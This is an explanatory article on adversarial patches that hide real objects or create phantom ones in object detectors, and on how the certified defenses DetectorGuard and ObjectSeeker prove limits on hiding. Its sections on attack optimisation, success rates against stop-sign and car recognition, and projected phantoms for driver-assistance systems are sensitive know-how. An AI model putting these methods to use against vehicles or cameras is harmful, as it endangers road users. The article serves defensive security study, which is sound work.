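# Hiding Attacks and Phantom-Object Attacks in Certified Patch Defenses for Object Detectors

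## What are hiding and phantom-object attacks, and what does a certificate promise?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds objects in an image, drawing a rectangle around each one and labeling it with a class such as "person" or "car". Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and military targeting systems use detectors. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image, in practice often a printed sticker or poster, whose pixels an attacker chooses so that the detector makes a mistake. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, while a phantom-object attack makes it report an object that isn't there.

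Most patch defenses are supported only by tests in which they withstood the attacks their designers tried. A smaller group comes with a certificate, a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every patch within stated limits. Two certified patch defenses exist for object detectors, both from Princeton University. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) proves that a patch cannot hide certain objects without triggering an alert. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) proves for a larger share of objects that the detector will keep reporting them. Neither proof covers phantom objects, and the reason starts with how researchers count a detector's errors.

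### Boxes, scores and errors

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box (four coordinates), a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many models also compute an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so many also run non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box of a class and discards the others that overlap it heavily (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

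For example, suppose a human annotator has drawn boxes around five objects in a 640-by-480-pixel street photograph: three pedestrians, a car and a bicycle. These boxes are the ground truth. With a score threshold of 0.5, the detector also returns five boxes. Four match the pedestrians and the car. The fifth surrounds a litter bin but is labeled "person". The bicycle is half in shadow and its box scores only 0.3, so the threshold removes it.

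A correct reported box is a true positive (TP), and there are four here. An incorrect one is a false positive (FP), and the only one here is the box around the litter bin. A ground-truth object with no correct box is a false negative (FN), and the only one here is the bicycle. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP/(TP+FP), or 4/5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, TP/(TP+FN), also 4/5. Suppose lowering the threshold to 0.25 recovers the bicycle but also adds two boxes that contain no object. Recall then rises to 5/5 and precision falls to 5/8. Because precision and recall depend on the threshold, papers usually report average precision, which averages precision over recall levels.

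A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class label and its box overlaps the ground-truth box enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000 pixels. A reported box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it, and together they cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the box passes. A box around only the top quarter of the pedestrian has an IoU of 0.25 and fails. This counts as two errors, since the box becomes a false positive and the pedestrian a false negative.

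Both certified defenses use a more lenient measure when they count successes under attack. This measure, intersection over area (IoA), is the share of the true box that the reported box covers. The shifted box has an IoA of 0.75 and the top-quarter box 0.25. A box around the entire photograph has an IoA of 1, although its IoU is barely above 0.01, because IoA doesn't penalize a box for being too big. Xiang and colleagues chose IoA because it fits the aim of stopping objects from disappearing, but they acknowledge that with an image-sized box, an operator learns only that a pedestrian is somewhere in the picture.

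### What the attacker may change

A proof against "any patch" needs a definition of a patch. The threat model supplies it by listing the regions the attacker may use: how many, what shape, what size, and in which positions. In the notation of Xiang and colleagues, the attacked image is

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x″

where x is the clean image, r is a grid with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, x″ is whatever the attacker wants to paint, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the region the attacker has complete freedom. Outside it, every pixel keeps its original value.

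Allowing arbitrary pixels in the region ignores the limits of printers and the effect of daylight on colours, but a proof that holds for arbitrary pixels also holds for printable ones. The proof doesn't cover changes outside the region. If a poster casts a shadow on the pavement beside it, the proof applies only if the region was drawn large enough to include the shadow. Proofs also usually assume a single patch, so they don't cover a second poster. This assumption limits the number of cases to check. Xiang and Mittal use a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on images of 416 by 416, which gives about 148,000 possible positions. Two such patches give more than ten billion combinations.

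Position matters a great deal, so both papers divide it into cases. In the over-patch case the patch lies on the object, in the close-patch case near it, and in the far-patch case well away from it. Xiang and colleagues draw the lines as follows. A patch with any pixel inside the object's box is an over-patch. A far-patch keeps a distance of more than 10% of the image's height and width, measured along the matching axis. Everything between counts as close. (The DetectorGuard paper measures distance on the network's internal feature grid, so the two sets of cases do not line up exactly.)

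A far patch, such as a sticker on a wall, can affect whether a detector finds a pedestrian across the road, because detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, built a physical patch that suppressed nearly every detection in the image without touching any of the objects.

The over-patch case is the hardest to defend. In the street photograph, a square patch with 1% of the image's pixels is about 55 pixels wide, enough to cover more than half of the 40-by-100 pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues found that 9.7% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, and 47.2% of those in the harder MS COCO, with 80 classes, take up less than 1% of their image. A patch of that size can completely cover many of these objects, and then neither a person nor a detector can find them. An attacker who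 can place the patch anywhere will place it on the object, so the certified figures for "any position" and for over-patches are identical.

### Which count each attack changes

Attackers have three goals, and the literature has several names for each. Hiding attacks are also called "object vanishing" or "false-negative attacks". Phantom-object attacks are also called "object fabrication", "appearing" or "false-positive attacks". Relabelling attacks (also "mislabeling" or "miscategorization") change the class but leave the box in place. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines all three.

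In the street scene, a single successful attack could remove a pedestrian's box, add a car box on an empty stretch of road, or change the real car's label to "bus".

| Event | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Hiding | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Phantom object | 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| Relabelling | 3 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 60% |

Hiding turns a true positive into a false negative. A phantom adds a false positive without changing the other counts. Relabelling a car as a bus causes both errors, because the "bus" box is wrong and the car no longer has a correct one. For real evaluations, Nguyen and colleagues likewise say that vanishing and miscategorization raise the rate of missed objects, while fabrication and miscategorization raise the rate of false reports. *TOG* (2020) shows the contrast on a photograph of a person riding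 a bicycle, using perturbations spread over the whole image instead of a patch. After the vanishing attack, the detector found neither the rider nor the bicycle, so recall collapsed. After the mislabeling attack, it returned the same boxes with the wrong classes, so precision fell.

Recall in the phantom row stays at 80%. With a hundred phantom cars it would still be 80%, but precision would fall below 4%. A guarantee about recall therefore doesn't limit the number of phantoms. The matching guarantee for phantoms would be certified precision, a proved lower bound on the share of reported objects that are correct.

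Xiang and Mittal started with hiding because they argue that a detector must find an object before it can name it. Their example is an autonomous car that mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian but can still brake. This is a good reason to put hiding before relabelling, but a weaker one to put it before phantom objects, because a car that brakes hard for nothing on a motorway is also dangerous.

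### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed that surviving past attacks can be weak evidence that a defense works. They tested two published defenses for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Local Gradient Smoothing damps parts of the image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Digital Watermarking blanks out dense areas where small pixel changes would strongly affect the classifier's error. Against a standard attack with a 42-by-42-pixel patch, about 2% of the image, classifiers kept 78% accuracy with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking. When the researchers optimised the patch to account for the defense, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. With a 60-by-60-pixel patch, it fell to 3% and 5%. In all these tests, the attacker could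 use only the corners of the image.

The original measurements were correct, but they showed only accuracy under a particular attack. That is an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack, since a cleverer attacker may find failures that the first one missed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, distinguish practical from certified defenses in the same way, since only a certified defense rules out a successful attack by any later attacker who stays within the threat model.

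Researchers continue to test detector defenses empirically, and the better studies include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense. *DisPatch* (2025), which uses an image-generating diffusion model to disarm patches, reports tests against several hiding attacks and against adaptive ones. In the paper's examples, an earlier defense called NutNet located the patches from two attacks but missed the one from a third, NatPatch. Such results help people choose a defense, but they don't guarantee any minimum performance against future attacks.

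A certified defense has two parts, which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) sets out formally for classifiers that assign several labels to one image. The inference procedure processes images and gives answers. The certification procedure takes an image, its ground-truth label and the threat model, and computes the worst result that any allowed patch could force. For ObjectSeeker, the property to certify for one object with true box b is this:

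for every x′ the attacker can make from x, the output contains some box b′ with IoA(b, b′) > T.

The evaluator chooses T, and the main results use T = 0, so any overlap is enough if the class label is right. On KITTI, a driving dataset, Xiang and colleagues set the detector to find 80% of objects on clean images and then certified 82.3% against far-patches. The certified figure is higher because ordinary recall has a stricter requirement, an IoU above 0.5.

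### An alert or an answer

A defense that suspects an attack can either raise an alert and give no detections, or try to give the right answer anyway. For classifiers, *CrossCert* (2024) calls the provable versions certified detection and certified recovery, where "detection" means detecting the attack, not objects. DetectorGuard raises alerts, while ObjectSeeker always gives an answer.

An alert suits a car whose driver can take over, which is the case Xiang and Mittal have in mind, but it suits an unattended camera much less. If DetectorGuard raises an alert on a clean image, they count every object in it as missed, so the street scene would score no true positives and five false negatives. On an attacked image, they count an alert as a success, because the attacker failed to hide the pedestrian unnoticed. The false alert rate is the share of clean images that trigger an alert. With the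 YOLOv4 detector on PASCAL VOC, it was 4.0%. At that rate, a camera running at 25 frames a second would raise one false alert every second on average if video frames behaved like independent photographs, which they do not quite do.

Under IoA, an answer is not a much stronger promise than an alert. Xiang and colleagues show that anyone can convert an alerting defense into an answering one with the same certified score by replacing each alert with one image-sized box for every class the defense can detect. On PASCAL VOC, that means twenty boxes around the whole picture. Each real object then has a box of its own class with an IoA of 1, so nothing is hidden, but the output is useless. ObjectSeeker's advantage is instead the quality of its ordinary output and a variant that certifies IoU against far-patches, where this conversion fails.

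### Certified recall belongs to a test set

The main metric for both defenses is certified recall, the share of ground-truth objects in a test set for which the certification procedure succeeds. If it succeeds for two of the five objects in the street scene, certified recall is 40%. In one configuration on PASCAL VOC, ObjectSeeker reached 68.0% against a far-patch with 1% of the image's pixels. This means that for 68.0% of the labelled objects in that test set, no such patch in any far position can hide the object.

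Attacks may fail less than 68% of the time, because attackers can choose their targets from the other 32% of objects. Some objects in that 32% may still be safe, because the procedure fails an object as soon as it cannot rule out an attack from one patch position, even if no patch there would work.

The operator of a deployed system also cannot tell which objects are certified. Certification requires a clean image with the true boxes marked, but a street camera delivers frames without annotations, and an attacker may already have put a patch in front of it. Xiang and Mittal note that their analysis needs the ground truth and their running defense does not use it; Xiang and colleagues likewise reserve certification for evaluation. So the operator knows what share of objects the method protected in a benchmark, but not whether a particular pedestrian on the screen is protected. An attacker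 with a copy of the defense and a clean photograph of the scene could find out by drawing the boxes by hand and running the certification procedure.

This whole family of methods is normally tested on clean images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) calls this common practice in its evaluation of certified alerts for classifiers. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, examined what it would take to certify an incoming image, again for classifiers. Several leading methods mask parts of the image, classify each masked view, and issue a certificate if every view gets the same label as the unmasked image. Suppose a patch has fooled the classifier on an image that was certified when clean. One of the masks covers the patch, and that masked view is identical to a view of the clean image, so it gets the true label. Because this differs from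 the unmasked image's label, the method cannot certify the image, though it may still recover the right label.

MRCert avoids this problem by testing combinations of up to four masks and applying different rules to clean and patched inputs. It was tested on patched images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Among the 224-by-224-pixel images that had fooled the undefended model, MRCert returned the right label with a valid certificate for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, the best earlier masking method, scored zero at both sizes. Even MRCert's certificate assumes that the classifier would have labelled the clean image correctly; otherwise, the certified label can be stable but wrong. The certificate also covers only one label per image, whereas a detector would need one for each box, on a frame with an unknown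 number of objects. Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker offers this.

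## How do the two attacks work, and how well have they worked on real systems?

An object detector scores many candidate boxes and discards almost all of them before it reports any objects. YOLOv3, the detector in many of the experiments below, lays three grids over a 416-by-416-pixel image, with 13, 26 and 52 cells on a side, and proposes three boxes in every cell. That makes 10,647 candidates, even if the scene contains only five objects. Hiding attacks push the scores of some candidates below the confidence threshold, and phantom-object attacks push the scores of some above it.

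### What each attack optimises

Let sᵢ(x′) be the score of candidate i on the attacked image x′, and τ the threshold. A hiding attack on a pedestrian succeeds if

sᵢ(x′) < τ for every candidate i that would count as a detection of that pedestrian.

A phantom-object attack succeeds if

sᵢ(x′) ≥ τ for at least one candidate i in a place where there is no such object.

In both attacks, an optimisation program changes the patch's pixels step by step. Nguyen and colleagues describe the aim as lowering the candidates' objectness scores in a hiding attack and raising them in a phantom-object attack. A hiding attack has to suppress every candidate, and one way to do this is to push down whichever currently scores highest, since the rest must then score lower still. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid cars this way in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. To create phantoms,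 Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, raised both the score at the patch's position and the probability of the class they wanted. A patch meant for printing also has to work from more than one viewpoint, so attackers usually optimise its average effect over many random changes of size, angle and brightness.

A hiding attack must meet more conditions than a phantom-object attack, but that doesn't make it harder in any single image. Most of the 10,647 candidates already score far below the threshold. The few that matter surround the same pedestrian and depend on nearly the same pixels, so their scores tend to fall together. A phantom needs only one candidate above the threshold, but its patch has to supply all the evidence for an object, whereas a hiding patch only has to disrupt existing evidence.

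Experiments disagree on which attack is easier. Lee and Kolter tested an earlier attack called DPatch, which tries to make the detector see an object at the patch and miss the others. When they limited the patch to valid pixel colours, the detector often reported it with high confidence but still found the real objects, so creating a phantom was easier than hiding real objects. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Zhao's two attacks on stop signs and got the opposite result. The hiding attack fooled the attacked model in about three times as many frames as the phantom attack. The difference between the two attacks matters much more when a system combines many frames.

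### Why a patch can hide an object it does not touch

A detector computes each score from a part of the image called the receptive field, which is usually much larger than the box. Training encourages the detector to use an object's surroundings as evidence, because stop signs, for example, tend to stand on poles beside roads. In outdoor tests by Zhao and colleagues, stickers on a stop sign hid it from YOLOv3 in 76.6% of frames when it had no pole, but in 53% when it was on its pole, which carried no sticker. A patch outside the object but inside the receptive field can interfere with this evidence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore link the smaller receptive fields of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, to its greater resistance to local changes.

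Lee and Kolter put a patch at random positions in images from MS COCO. With a score threshold of 0.5, the patch lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision (average precision, averaged over the classes) from 40.9% to 7.2%. Under the same limits, DPatch lowered it only to 26.8%. Lee and Kolter's patch also drew most of the detector's candidate boxes to itself. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide and covered 3.7% to 8.3% of the image's area, several times as much as the 1% patch in ObjectSeeker's headline results.

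They then printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam. It suppressed detections of objects, including moving ones, from several positions. It had less effect on distant objects, had to be larger when it was off to one side, and failed against objects detected with high enough confidence. They documented this test with pictures but gave no success rate.

### Early tests with signs, people and projectors

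Physical attacks of both kinds date from 2018, when Song and colleagues attacked stop-sign detection in YOLOv2, according to *Suppress with a Patch* (2022). Zhao reports that the hiding attack worked from up to 9 metres away and the phantom-object attack from up to 3 metres. A year later, Thys and colleagues attacked person detection. Volunteers who held up the team's printed board evaded YOLOv2, according to *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), though Du and colleagues note that attacks made for YOLOv2 did not transfer well to YOLOv3.

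Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed early comparison. They covered 20–25% of a real stop sign's face with stickers to hide it, and put up a 60-by-60-centimetre poster to create a phantom one. They filmed both with phones from up to 25 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, then measured the share of video frames in which the detector was wrong. These were white-box attacks, meaning the attacker had full access to the detector.

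Hiding worked better from far away, with an average success rate of 89% at 20–25 metres and 70% at 10–15 metres. The phantom worked better close up. On a cloudy day it succeeded in more than 98% of frames at 5–10 metres, while in sunshine its success dropped quickly beyond 15 metres. A closer camera captures more detail, which helps the detector recognise both real and fake signs. These are also the distances at which each attack does the most harm, because a car that first detects a stop sign at 10 metres may not stop in time, and one that suddenly detects a phantom sign at 10 metres may brake hard.

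The researchers also drove past the signs with a phone mounted inside the car and ran the detector on the recordings.

| Drive | Hiding | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, 6 km/h | 75% | 63% |
| Straight road, 30 km/h | 72% | 76% |
| Turn at a crossroad, 6 km/h | 64% | 81% |
| Turn at a crossroad, 30 km/h | 60% | 78% |

Neither attack is clearly stronger here, but the gap was larger when Zhao and colleagues ran Mask R-CNN on outdoor recordings of attacks made for YOLOv3. Hiding succeeded in 9% of frames and the phantom in 56.2%. They attribute this to Mask R-CNN being very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real sign hard to hide and a phantom one easy to create. Lowering a detector's score threshold also makes hiding harder and phantoms easier.

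Other phantoms need no optimisation. *Ghost Attack* (2026) recounts that in 2020 Nassi and colleagues projected flat images of pedestrians and road signs near cars, whose driver-assistance systems took them for real objects. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report* (January 2021), an image had to appear for only 0.42 seconds to fool Tesla's system and 0.125 seconds to fool one from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras. *MobilBye* (2019) described a camera-spoofing attack on a Mobileye system that a drone could carry out, and *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposed embedding inconspicuous road signs in printed advertisements. A patch certificate's threat model covers a projected pedestrian that fits inside the allowed region, even though the image is an ordinary picture of a person.

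### Vehicles seen from above

Du and colleagues tested patches in aerial images, where the target is small and the camera is far away. They put printed patches of 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, or laid three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the cars. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The roof patches cut the cars' average objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value in the street, and to between 21% and 75% in the car park. The strips, tested in the street, cut it to 43% for one car and 75% for another.

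An attack can lower a car's score without making the detector miss the car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, cutting the score to 75% of its normal value leaves about 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. The detector misses it if the attack cuts the score to 20% of normal, or 0.18.

When Du and colleagues pasted the patches into images digitally, the strips had beaten the roof patches, with average score reductions of 81% and 71%. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same order in new digital tests, at 86% and 73%. They suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb, while a roof patch moves with the car. (Three strips would also fall outside a certificate that assumes a single patch.)

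Woo and Lee's control test helps show how much of such damage comes from optimising the patch. The optimised roof patch reduced mean average precision from 56% to 6%, but a patch of random pixels reduced it to 20%. So covering the roof with any busy pattern caused about 70% of the drop.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), mostly from the RAND Corporation, reported much less success with physical patches. They trained patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN. When pasted into images digitally, the patches produced many phantom objects within their own area and, on some datasets, also suppressed detections of real vehicles outside it. The researchers then printed patches up to 1.2 metres square, fixed them to a Jeep or laid them on the ground in the California desert, and filmed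 them from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. They found no frame in which a patch worked, either for hiding objects or for creating phantom ones.

The printed sheets still produced many phantom detections in close-up phone photographs, so the patches themselves were not defective. Hartnett and colleagues think scale was the main problem. In one set of satellite images, the digital patch corresponded to a square 48 metres wide on the ground, about 40 times as wide as the printed sheet. Even in a purely digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Du's team had optimised its patches on photographs of the same two sites, taken from similar heights, and had varied the patch size during optimisation. Knowing where the camera will be therefore greatly improves an attacker's prospects. Hartnett and colleagues add that attackers have cheaper options, such as throwing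 a plastic sheet over a stop sign.

### Recent tests and the effect of memory

Two recent tests on pedestrians measured only hiding attacks. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest while a phone filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them completely when it carried the patch. The patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best from the front at 1 to 1.5 metres and acceptably at 30 degrees to either side. That range may be enough to get past a camera at a door, but it matters little for a car at 60 km/h, which needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road.

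In a study presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang and colleagues tested the commercial traffic sign recognition systems built into four car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked on unfamiliar detectors in the physical world, and prepared each one on two publicly available detectors. They tested these attacks on the stop signs and 25 mph signs that each car could recognise, for a total of 30 combinations. Each combination was tested in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

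Two of the 30 worked, or 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and both worked on all three runs. So a published attack can reliably defeat a product on the road, but it may not work against another model.

Part of the explanation may be that the cars store detections in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

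With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed during the whole approach, because a single lapse is enough for the car to store the sign. A phantom has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues divided the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j, the rates for the whole approach are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

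phantom: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five independent stretches of the approach, hiding succeeds 3% of the time because it must work in all five, while a phantom succeeds 97% of the time because it needs only one. One weak stretch can make a hiding attack fail. An attack called FTE fooled the model in 47.5% of frames on average, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Its success rate over the whole approach was 5.2%.

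Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to measurements of Zhao's two attacks, which were printed and then filmed outdoors. A transfer attack is prepared on one model and used on others.

| Attack setting | Hiding, average over frames | Hiding, with memory | Phantom, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

When memory across frames was taken into account, the phantom-object attack was about twice as successful as the hiding attack in the white-box setting and five times as successful in the transfer setting, although hiding had looked stronger when each frame was considered separately.

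The phantom figures come from academic detectors, with the effect of memory calculated, because the researchers tested real cars only for hiding attacks. Multiplying the rates also assumes the stretches are independent. In practice, a patch that works in one stretch is probably more likely than average to work in the next, because the sticker and the light are the same. That would raise the hiding figures and lower the phantom ones, so the real gap between them is probably smaller.

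Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on the road. The only car without it resisted all six hiding attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones must also matter.

Wang and colleagues point out that, in a car with this kind of memory, a defense against hiding needs to work in only one of the stretches, while a defense against phantoms must work in all of them. A system that waited for several detections in a row before reacting would make phantom attacks harder and hiding attacks easier, but it would also react later to real objects. The projected images that fooled the Mobileye system would have lasted about three frames on a camera running at 25 frames a second.

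## How does DetectorGuard prove that an object cannot be hidden silently?

DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal presented at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2021, treats each video frame as a separate picture and runs two models on it. The base detector is an ordinary detector such as YOLOv4, which draws accurate boxes but has no protection against patches. The objectness predictor is much cruder and only marks where some object seems to be, but its design limits how much of its output a patch can change. If the predictor marks a place where the base detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian unnoticed has to make both models miss the pedestrian, so the proof only needs to show that the predictor will still mark the pedestrian despite the patch.

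### How the objectness predictor works

A neural network for images computes a grid of features, each of which depends only on the pixels in one region of the image, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than a typical input image, so a small patch can affect most of the features. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, found that a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of the ImageNet images they tested.

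DetectorGuard instead uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 originally meant to make classifiers easier to interpret. Its smaller filters shrink the receptive field to 33 by 33 pixels. Neighbouring features look at regions 8 pixels apart, so a 416-by-416-pixel image produces a grid of 48 by 48 features. A final layer turns each feature into a set of local scores, one for each object class and one for "background". The predictor then processes the scores in four steps:

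1. It raises every negative local score to zero.
2. It slides a window of 8 by 8 features over the grid. At each of the 1,681 window positions it adds up the local scores inside, class by class, and gives these totals to every grid point in the window.
3. At each grid point it adds up the totals from all the windows that cover the point. It keeps only the highest sum among the object classes and forgets which class that was.
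4. It writes a 1 at the grid point if the sum exceeds 64 × T, and a 0 otherwise. A point away from the border lies in 64 windows, so it needs an average of more than T per window.

The result is the objectness map. Xiang and Mittal set the binarising threshold T to 32 for PASCAL VOC, 36 for MS COCO and 11 for KITTI.

The proof depends on the clipping in step 1. Without it, an attacker could drive a single feature's "person" score to minus one million and outweigh all the real evidence around it. Clipping reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary images, since Xiang and colleagues found in their PatchGuard experiments that negative scores contribute little to correct predictions.

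### Matching boxes to the map

The third component, the objectness explainer, compares the two outputs. For each box from the base detector, it treats any 1s (marked points) inside that box on the map as explained and erases them. It then searches the remaining 1s for a cluster using DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. With the default settings, a cluster needs at least one point with 24 marked points within 3 grid steps. Only 29 grid points lie that close to any point, counting the point itself, so a few scattered 1s don't trigger anything, and a cluster must contain an almost solid disc about seven grid points wide.

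The comparison has three possible outcomes:

- A match occurs when a box and high objectness coincide, as they should for a clearly visible pedestrian. DetectorGuard keeps the box.
- A malicious mismatch occurs when a cluster has no box to explain it, for instance because a patch has removed the pedestrian's box. DetectorGuard raises an alert and returns no boxes for the whole image.
- A benign mismatch occurs when there is a box but no objectness under it, as might happen with the bicycle in half shadow. DetectorGuard assumes that the predictor has missed a real object and keeps the box, which also means that a phantom box raises no alert.

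These rules let a weak classifier guard a strong detector without degrading its output. BagNet mixes up similar classes, labels some background as objects and misses many objects. Mixing up classes has no effect because step 3 discards the class. Missed objects are harmless on clean images because DetectorGuard keeps the base detector's box in a benign mismatch. Only background labeled as an object can cause trouble, because it may form an unexplained cluster and trigger a false alert. Xiang and Mittal therefore tuned the predictor to avoid this error and accepted that it would miss more objects. This choice explains most of the method's weakness under attack.

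### The proof

The certification procedure takes a clean image, the annotated box of one object and a set of allowed patch positions. It first runs DetectorGuard on the clean image and rejects the object if DetectorGuard doesn't detect it. Then it checks the patch positions one at a time.

For each position, the procedure lists the corrupted features, meaning those whose receptive field contains at least one pixel of the patch. All other features have exactly the same values whether the patch is there or not. The attacker can choose the patch to move the corrupted local scores up or down, but after clipping none of them can be below zero. If zₖ(x) is the local score of feature k for some object class on the clean image x, and x′ is any attacked image with the patch in this position, then the total for a window W satisfies

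Σ max(0, zₖ(x′)) over all k in W ≥ Σ max(0, zₖ(x)) over the uncorrupted k in W.

The right-hand side contains nothing the attacker controls. It is what remains when every corrupted score is set to zero, and it can be computed from the clean image alone.

The procedure builds a worst-case objectness map from these lower bounds. Adding up windows, taking the highest class and applying the threshold all preserve the bounds, because raising an input to any of these steps never lowers its output. Every 1 in the worst-case map is therefore also a 1 in the map of any attacked image. The attacker can add more 1s, but extra points cannot break up a DBSCAN cluster. Raising the background score doesn't help the attacker either, since step 3 ignores it.

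Finally, the procedure cuts out the part of the worst-case map inside the object's box and looks for a cluster there. Any cluster it finds will also be in the predictor's map during a real attack. If the base detector draws no box over that cluster, the explainer leaves it unexplained and DetectorGuard raises an alert. If there is no alert, some box must have erased at least part of the cluster, and that box overlaps the object. The object is certified if the procedure finds a cluster for every allowed patch position.

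The proof makes no assumption about what the base detector returns under attack, and even allows it to return nothing, so the same argument works for YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN or a newer model. Checking patch positions on the feature grid also keeps the search manageable. Xiang and Mittal count about 1,600 grid positions for a 32-by-32 patch, roughly a hundredth of the number of pixel positions.

### What counts as a detection

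The theorem guarantees that DetectorGuard will either detect part of the object or raise an alert, but "detect" has a weak meaning. The map contains no class labels, so a pedestrian whom the base detector labels as a car counts as detected. Xiang and colleagues point out in the ObjectSeeker paper that DetectorGuard's design cannot protect the label, and that a box covering even a tiny part of the object counts as a detection.

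DetectorGuard can also fail to raise an alert when objects overlap. Suppose a pedestrian stands in front of a parked car, and a patch removes the pedestrian's box but leaves the car's. The car's box covers the pedestrian's part of the map, so the explainer erases the cluster and no alert follows. The theorem still holds because a box overlaps the pedestrian, but the output shows only the car. An attacker could also try to suppress the alert by creating a large phantom box over the pedestrian.

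The overlap is also slightly looser than it sounds, because the explainer measures it on the feature grid, where a box includes every feature that any of its pixels can affect. By the paper's mapping formula, two boxes up to about 30 pixels apart can share a column of features, and erasing one column may be enough to break up a borderline cluster.

Xiang and Mittal defend the partial-detection standard by arguing that a self-driving car can respond correctly once it has detected part of a pedestrian or another vehicle. That is reasonable when the partial box comes from the pedestrian, but much less so when it comes from a parked car that the self-driving car is going to drive past. They also suggest lowering T. This puts more 1s on the map, so the attacker has to leave a larger box to explain them, but it also causes more false alerts.

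### How many features one patch can corrupt

The strength of the certificate depends on how many scores the procedure has to set to zero. The bound comes from PatchGuard. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide and the stride s pixels, the patch corrupts at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features along each side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. To see why, imagine a receptive field sliding along one row of pixels. It touches the patch from the moment its right edge reaches the patch's first pixel until its left edge leaves the last one. That gives p + r − 1 starting positions, but the network only computes a feature at every s-th position.

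For DetectorGuard, p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, so the bound is 64 / 8 = 8. One patch can corrupt a block of 8 by 8 features. This is less than 3% of the 2,304 features in the grid, but it is exactly the size of the predictor's window, so the patch can leave a window with no reliable evidence.

A large object can still show up in the map when a block of its features is corrupted. Suppose all the features across a big dog score equally well for "dog". The 64 windows that cover the middle of the corrupted block extend beyond it to different degrees, so together they keep 44% of their original "dog" score. Windows that cover a point near a corner of the block keep 68%. Even if the corruption leaves a hole in the map, the rest of the dog can still form a cluster.

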